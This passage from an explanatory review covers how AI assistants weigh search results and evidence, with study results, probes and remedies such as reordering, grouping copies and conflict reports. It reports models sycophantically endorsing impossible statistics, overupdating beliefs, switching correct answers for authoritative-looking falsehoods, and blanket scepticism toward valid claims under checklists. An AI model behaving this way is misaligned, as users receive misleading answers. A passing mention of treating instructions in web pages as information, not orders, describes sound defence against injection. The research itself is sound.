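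| Model | Retention: named the flaw when alone | Retention: questioned it in a thread | Disease: named the flaw when alone | Disease: questioned it in a thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15.4% | 96% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 29.4% | 97% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23.7% | 84% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 16.3% | 93% | 3.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 12.4% | 75% | 1.1% |
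| GPT-5.4 | 100% | – | 20% | – |

No model named the flaw in the advertising p-value more than 23% of the time, even when it saw the message alone. The p-value therefore influenced models in those threads mainly because they lacked the knowledge to spot the flaw, rather than because they failed to use knowledge they had.

Models that questioned a statistic often relied on the analyst anyway. In the retention threads, the three Claude models still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of the cases where they had raised a doubt. Opus 4.5 called one interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the same estimate as the most methodologically rigorous and adopted it in full. In the worked example above, Sonnet 4.5 also called the interval suspicious.

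This is more reasonable than it looks, because in many threads the senior colleague offers a gut feeling and the other two sources give a figure with little or no explanation. A careful person might still prefer an analyst with 2,400 customer records and one bad interval, but would rely on the analyst less than before and tell the reader about the problem.

The pooled figure of 74% also combines subjects that had different results. In the retention threads, where the flaw was visible in the numbers themselves, three models gave the analyst about the same weight with the impossible interval as with the method alone. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. For Opus 4.5, this share was 60% with the method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with the impossible interval. In the same order, the shares were 44%, 66% and 44% for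 Sonnet 4.5, and 45%, 62% and 46% for GPT-5.4.

In the disease threads, the implausible correlation (0.97) gave the analyst more influence than the valid one (0.71) did. For Opus 4.5, the share rose from 75% to 84%. A correlation of 0.97 would be stronger evidence if it were real, so a model that doesn't check whether it is plausible has good reason to give it more weight. But most of the models identified the flaw when they saw the message alone, so the disease threads are the best evidence that models can recognize a flaw and still fail to take it into account.

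Other information that should matter had little effect. When a source disclosed a conflict of interest, the index changed by an average of 0.018, about 4% of the effect of a sensible method with valid statistics.

### Signals inside the model

Pradhan and Goley also used probes to look for traces of these judgements in the internal activity of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. A probe is a simple program trained to tell two kinds of text apart using only the numbers that represent them inside the model. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by recognising particular words. They scored each probe on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

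Probes for the type of method scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, so both models represent the difference between a suitable method and misplaced jargon in much the same way across subjects. Probes for distinguishing valid from impossible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing.

With only the analyst's message as input, probes for valid statistics scored 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that reading several sources together suppresses the signal, but two details weaken this conclusion. Some of those probes were consistently wrong on the new subject, which the researchers counted as success because a reversed signal is still a signal. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on retention threads scored 0.995 with all four sources present, so the model did represent the impossible interval in a thread, but in a form that did not carry over to other subjects.

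After more training, OLMo still relied on impossible statistics almost as much as on valid ones. Across four stages of its later training, from imitating example answers to practising on problems with checkable solutions, the gap in reliance between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06 on the index. The gap between a suitable method and jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61. Checkable problems usually supply correct numbers, so they give a model little practice in detecting wrong ones.

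### Why warnings did not solve it

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions to get the model to check its sources. The first, a general request to evaluate all sources critically, had little effect. The second told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and the third listed the kinds of check that would expose the flaws. The table gives the index for impossible statistics first and valid ones second.

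| Model | No instruction | Verify the statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

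A good instruction would make models rely less on impossible statistics without making them rely less on valid ones. None of the instructions did this. With the checklist, Sonnet 4.5 relied much less on impossible statistics, but its reliance on valid ones also fell, from 0.72 to 0.42. Qwen and OLMo relied more on both. When reviewing single messages, all six models criticised every valid claim they saw, which suggests a reason the instructions failed. A model that finds fault with everything when asked to look for faults will also distrust good evidence.

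Pradhan and Goley's description of the result as blanket scepticism is too harsh for some models. The checklist widened the gap between reliance on valid statistics and reliance on impossible ones in all six models. For GPT-5.4, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28, with almost no loss of reliance on valid statistics. For Opus 4.5, the simpler instruction to verify the statistics widened it from 0.01 to 0.20. However, the checklist is unrealistic because whoever writes it has to know what kind of error to expect.

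### How far evidence should move a belief

Besides spotting bad evidence, a model has to change its confidence by the right amount. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested models against three principles from Bayesian epistemology, the theory that beliefs come in degrees and should follow the rules of probability. The principles are that confidence in a claim should rise with evidence for it, fall with evidence against it and stay the same when the evidence is irrelevant.

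They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and asked for an answer and a confidence level. These are the results for GPT-4o on 200 science questions:

| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Good evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Good evidence plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting evidence only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
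| The right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Evidence for a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

GPT-4o followed the first principle and roughly followed the second, but it broke the third, because irrelevant text lowered its confidence. When good evidence was also present, contradictions hardly affected its confidence or accuracy, so it was mostly right to discount them. It also usually adopted an answer that came from a guess, perhaps because it recognised the answer as correct.

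GPT-3.5 did much worse on arithmetic problems. Misleading explanations raised its average confidence from 74% to 93%, while the share of correct answers fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. This is a serious failure of accuracy, but it does not strictly break the second principle, because Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If the false explanation led the model to a new answer, a Bayesian who trusted the explanation should also be more confident in that answer.

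Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* by fixing the claim in advance. They gave models a biological hypothesis (for example, that a drug reduces the activity of a gene) and then revealed up to 16 results from related experiments. The models stated the probability that the hypothesis was true, and the researchers compared that probability with the result of an experiment the models had not seen.

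Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one as more likely about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. Yet the probabilities they gave were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%, mainly because they were too low.

Every model also changed its beliefs too much in response to evidence. The worst was Qwen3-30B answering without written reasoning. When it multiplied the odds of a hypothesis by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. After Igoe and colleagues trained the same model on hypotheses with known outcomes, the justified factor for a tenfold change rose to nearly 8. The order of the evidence also affected the models' beliefs, although the same results should lead to the same conclusion in any order.

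### If an assistant ignored the ranking

If a model ignored rank and judged the text, the problem of borrowed trust would remain unless the model also checked what the text says. In these experiments, models responded to whether a page described a sensible method and to how closely the page matched the question, and the search engine has already measured that match.

A page's appearance is also easier to fake than some of the signals behind its ranking. The content farm in the footbridge example can repeat the question in its first line and claim that the date comes from an analysis of 2,400 pedestrian reports, but it can't easily get respected websites to link to it. An assistant that ignored rank and relied on such details could be easier to fool than one that used the ranking.

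The case for judging content is stronger for models that can find its flaws. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible confidence interval no extra credit in the retention threads, and most models could explain what was wrong with it when asked. They were weakest when spotting a flaw required specialist knowledge or when nothing prompted them to look for one. Statistical skill would not help in the footbridge case, where the model would have to find the council's notice or another record.

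None of the main experiments let models look beyond the text they were given. Wan and colleagues supplied two passages without their web addresses, and Pradhan and Goley supplied one closed thread. With live search, a model could search for the original study, its publisher and any criticism of it. It might do better than in these tests, or it might stop at the first page that describes a convincing method.

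Live search would also show whether a persuasive page reaches the model at all. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a test called SAGEO Arena, with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Rewriting the body of a page to attract citations made the page about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results and reduced its final citations by about 6%. Suppose an edit lowers a page's chance of reaching the model from 50% to 40%, but raises its chance of being cited once there from 30% to 36%. Its overall chance of being cited then falls from 15% to 14.4%. Edits that add the words of the question could instead improve both the page's rank and its influence on the model.

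How models weigh evidence is best tested on a closed copy of the web, because nobody should publish false pages on the real one. Researchers could make three versions of the same page, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none, and let the search engine rank them. They would then record whether the model received each version, opened it, searched for the original data and accepted the claim. These records would help show whether a model accepted an impossible figure because it judged the evidence badly or because it never looked for the data.

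## How assistants could be made to weigh sources better

Developers can try to improve how an assistant judges sources by training it on written guidance. They can also change what the model receives and check its claims before it answers.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. The document groups search results with shared documents and the output of other tools, and asks Claude to judge how far to trust each. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". If a page contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not as orders.

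This leaves Claude to decide which websites are unreliable. Askell and Carlsmith list the weighing of search results as a subject on which Anthropic might give more specific guidance, but the company may use such guidance in training without publishing it. They generally prefer judgement to rules, because rules can fail in unforeseen situations, but they accept firm rules where their absence would encourage manipulation. Web search is such a case, because many people profit from being cited. But a spammer who knows that a model trusts pages with references can add references, whereas a rule that counts copies as one source is harder to exploit.

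In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asks its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources, but that passage doesn't define "reliable". Models should give differing views attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, because many people may accept a claim that rests on a single article. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the new version clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises, which would matter if a user asked why the footbridge closed in March. The notes list no change to the guidance on choosing sources.

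None of these passages mentions search rank, so a model could follow them all and still treat first place in the results as a sign that a page is reliable.

Zhong and colleagues use explicit rules to check sources in their system at Baidu. Government and company websites pass automatically. An individual passes only if their field fully matches the subject of the query and a check of their identity, publishing history and audience finds no problem. A doctor can therefore count as a source on how often to take ibuprofen. Compared with judging by type of website alone, the rules raised the share of answers that passed an automatic quality check by 5.2 percentage points. Human judges comparing old and new answers preferred the new one somewhat more often, by 2.7 points.

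The rules have obvious gaps. A content farm run by a company might automatically pass as a company website. The rules also give credit for popularity again. In one example, a phone reviewer qualifies as a source on whether to buy an iPhone partly because they have more than 100 million followers.

### Taking the order out of the evidence

Warnings in the prompt have mostly failed to make models better at weighing sources, so removing a misleading signal may work better than telling a model to ignore it.

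To counter position effects, an assistant can answer the same question with the pages in different orders and compare the results. Han and colleagues' results on health questions allow an estimate of the benefit. It uses the models' accuracy with the correct page first (82.5%) and last (71.4%), and the share of answers that changed with the order (18.6%):

- right in both orders = (82.5 + 71.4 − 18.6) ÷ 2, or about 67.7%
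- same answer in both orders = 100 − 18.6, or 81.4%
- accuracy when the two answers match = 67.7 ÷ 81.4, or about 83%

A model that read the pages in one random order would be right about 77% of the time. An assistant that read them in both orders and answered only when the two answers matched would be right on 83% of the questions it answered, but would leave 19% of all questions unanswered. Users would lose little on those, because a single random order would give the right answer exactly half the time.

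Writing the answer from two orders of the pages takes roughly twice as much computation as writing it from one. Five pages can be arranged in 120 orders, but five rotations put every page in every position once. Reordering can't correct an error that occurs in every order, though. The three copied pages about the footbridge, for example, might lead a model to answer March however they are arranged. Zhong and colleagues use shuffling more narrowly, to check their system's estimates of how much each document contributed to an answer. The system accepts estimates that agree across orders and re-examines the rest.

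Hiding the ranking is a remedy for rank inference. The search tool would shuffle the pages, remove any numbers, and show each page's publisher, date and stated origin. Some page still comes first, so position effects remain, but they no longer always favour the top-ranked page. The model also loses whatever real information the rank carried. If respected websites link to a page, the tool could show this directly, and the model could then count that fact once.

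The labels can also mislead. Models give weight to famous names, and a recently published page may contain old information. Zhong and colleagues describe a search in August 2026 for the spokesperson of the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee. A page about two weeks old named the skier Eileen Gu, but it described a 2021 deal that was no longer current. A page from 2024 naming Liu Yifei was still correct. When their system estimated the date of the information instead of relying on the publication date, the automatic pass rate rose by 4.1 points and human judges preferred the new answers by a margin of 3.5 points.

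Language models tend to treat repeated text as extra support. Schuster and colleagues reduced this tendency by fine-tuning, and grouping copies also addresses it. A program can compare pages for shared wording, links and mistakes, then present each group to the model as one source. Comparing twelve documents takes little computation because they make only 66 pairs. Reworded copies are harder to recognise.

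Zhong and colleagues' system merges passages that give the same information and records where each came from. It does this to save space in the model's input, not to count independent support. Together with other changes to how the system arranges material, merging raised the pass rate by 1.8 points. One of their measures of search quality may even penalise corroboration. When several documents are highly redundant, one keeps its score and the others get zero, so a second source that confirmed the month in similar words could score zero.

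### Checking claims and searching again

A single persuasive page can badly mislead an assistant, as planted articles did in the Synthetic Web benchmark. An assistant could guard against this by requiring a second source with a different origin before it states a contested claim as fact.

The claim check that Zhong and colleagues describe comes close to this. Their system splits a page into separate factual claims, writes a search query for each and compares the claim with the results. It labels a claim corroborated if qualified evidence agrees with it, contradicted if such evidence conflicts with it, and unresolved if there isn't enough evidence. It never treats an unresolved claim as correct, and it keeps a page only if it can corroborate every checkable claim the page would contribute to the answer.

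Adding this check raised the automatic pass rate by 3.9 points, and human judges preferred the new answers by 4.2 points. The human comparison is the better evidence because a language model graded the pass rate, but in both cases Baidu's engineers and their partners were testing their own system.

The all-or-nothing rule also discards good pages. If the system can find corroboration for 90% of true claims, a page that contributes five true claims would pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Dropping only the claim that failed would keep the other four.

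A more serious problem is that sources that agree may not be independent. If the system checked the March date and accepted one of the copied pages as qualified evidence, it would mark the claim as corroborated. An assistant therefore has to trace the origin of the pages it finds during the check, as well as those it started with.

Searching again helps when the right page is missing or when a model has stopped at the first ready-made answer. Zhong and colleagues use a simulator that checks a finished answer for missing or contradicted information and writes a new query to address what it finds. It then produces another answer and keeps the best one so far, even if that isn't the latest. The simulator provides feedback to train the search system. Training on this kind of feedback instead of clicks raised the pass rate by 4.2 points, but the researchers don't report separately how much the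 extra searches helped.

A second search helps little if the query repeats the disputed claim. Searching for "footbridge closed March" will mostly find more pages that give March as the date. Searching for the first diverted bus could find evidence from a source that learned the date independently.

### Telling the reader that sources disagree

An assistant that cannot resolve a conflict can at least report it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether an answer does so. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and compares each claim with each document, which can support it, contradict it or be irrelevant. One score is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The other is an average over all claims of this ratio:

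conflict ratio = contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so a sentence that reports both sides can avoid a penalty. The footbridge example shows what the ratio rewards, if each answer counts as one claim and the newspaper learned the month from the engineer:

| Answer | Ratio if every page counts | Ratio if each origin counts once |
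|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| The bridge closed in May | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Some sites say March, but the council and the local newspaper say May | 0 | 0 |

ConflictScore counts every page, so it would rate "March" above the better-supported "May". Grouping the copies before counting would reverse that order. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all documents as equally reliable.

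The method correctly classified whether documents disagreed for 93.5% of 2,293 test claims, but getting models to report the disagreement was harder. Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting pages on 100 contentious subjects and asked for short reports. In GPT-5.4 mini's reports, 51.3% of claims had documents on both sides, and detailed instructions to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this only to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the same instructions raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%. The scoring may explain some of this, since "A reports X; B reports Y" can count as two one-sided claims.

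Telling models about specific conflicts worked better. In another test, four models used ten Google results per question to choose between a true and a false answer. The questions were designed to catch common falsehoods. The models then received the conflicts that ConflictScore had found and answered again.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt stressing evidence | Revised after conflict report |
|---|---|---|---|
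| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Part of the gain may come from the second attempt, which the other two conditions apparently did not include. But the revisions were selective. On questions with detected conflicts, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

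One failure shows why a report that sources disagree is not enough. A model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the report, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages said chewing was illegal too.

Liu and colleagues also had gpt-oss-20b judge how trustworthy the documents were before it revised its answers. Accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer on a test of roughly 800 questions. That difference is too small to show whether the extra step helps.

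The method is also slow. Checking the 2,293 test claims took about six hours, or 9.7 seconds each. For an answer with 20 claims, comparing each claim with each of 12 documents takes 240 comparisons. Checking only the most important claims would be faster.

An experiment with 261 people gives little reason to rely on readers to check sources themselves. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, asked each person one medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. Of those who saw ordinary search results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who saw a deliberately wrong AI overview above the results. A third group saw the same kind of overview beside a chatbot that coached them in checking sources, and 52.2% answered correctly. The nine-point difference between the two groups that saw an overview could easily be due to chance.

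The coaching also took time that people could have spent reading the sources. Only 42.4% of the people with the chatbot opened any search result, compared with 85.2% of those who saw ordinary results. A plain sentence about the disagreement would take readers less effort, although Bink and colleagues did not test one.

### The footbridge, step by step

These remedies work best in combination. For the footbridge question, an assistant could proceed as follows, with invented numbers for the strength of each source:

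1. It opens result 1 first, because rank is a reasonable guide to what to read. The extracts of results 2 and 3 repeat the same wording, so it moves on to results 4 and 5. Had it read only the top three, it would have found no disagreement.
2. The search tool shuffles the pages and removes their rank. From here on, rank plays no part in deciding what to believe.
3. The assistant groups results 1 to 3 as one origin. The council's notice is another. The newspaper interviewed the engineer, but may have copied the month from the notice.
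4. It weighs each origin on this particular question. The content farm has no known access to the facts, so it multiplies the odds of March by only 1.2. The notice multiplies the odds of May by 3, and the newspaper, which may not be independent, by 1.4. If the two months started out equally likely, the odds are now 3.5 to 1 for May (3 × 1.4 ÷ 1.2), a probability of 0.78.
5. It searches for evidence that the bridge actually closed, without naming either month. Suppose it finds a bus company's record of a diversion that began in May. If that is independent and also deserves a factor of 3, the odds rise to 10.5 to 1, a probability of 0.91.
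6. It runs the final comparison again with the evidence in a different order. If the answer changed, it would treat the question as unresolved.
7. It answers that the bridge closed in May, cites the council and the bus company, and adds that several websites give March but all repeat one article.

If the second search found nothing, the assistant should say that the council's notice gives May and that it could not confirm the actual closure.

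### Objections to the procedure

Running every step on every question would be slow and expensive, and most questions don't need it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which contradictory evidence came up for 25% of questions. If the full procedure cost five times as much as an ordinary answer and ran only on that quarter, the average cost would double (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). But disagreement can't be the only trigger, because copied pages agree with each other. The assistant should also check further when all the support comes from one origin or when an error could do serious harm.

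Reporting disagreement can create false balance by making a weak claim seem to deserve as much attention as a strong one. An assistant trained only to lower its ConflictScore might learn to mention every eccentric page. OpenAI tells its models to avoid false neutrality when there is no valid opposing view, and the same principle can apply here. The assistant should mention March as an error the user may have seen elsewhere and explain why it is wrong. It should present two answers as open only when both have serious support.

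Someone also has to decide which publishers count as reliable. In Zhong and colleagues' system, government websites pass the source check automatically, which is a poor rule when the question is whether a government has done something wrong. The best approach is for the assistant to ask how a publisher would know the answer to the particular question and what it stands to gain, and to show the user that reasoning. This leaves less room for political preference than giving each publisher one overall score, but developers still choose the examples and rules from which a model learns, and outsiders cannot examine guidance that a company keeps private.

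Stricter checks could hurt small and new publishers most. An individual with no publishing history would probably fail Zhong and colleagues' profile check, even with a dated photograph of the barriers going up. Strictly requiring a second source would also suppress exclusive reports, which nobody else has confirmed yet. An assistant can avoid much of this harm by treating an unknown source as a lead to investigate. If the photograph shows the bridge and its date is confirmed, it is good evidence regardless of who posted it. The assistant can also include an exclusive in its answer, attribute it to the newspaper, and note that nobody else has confirmed it.
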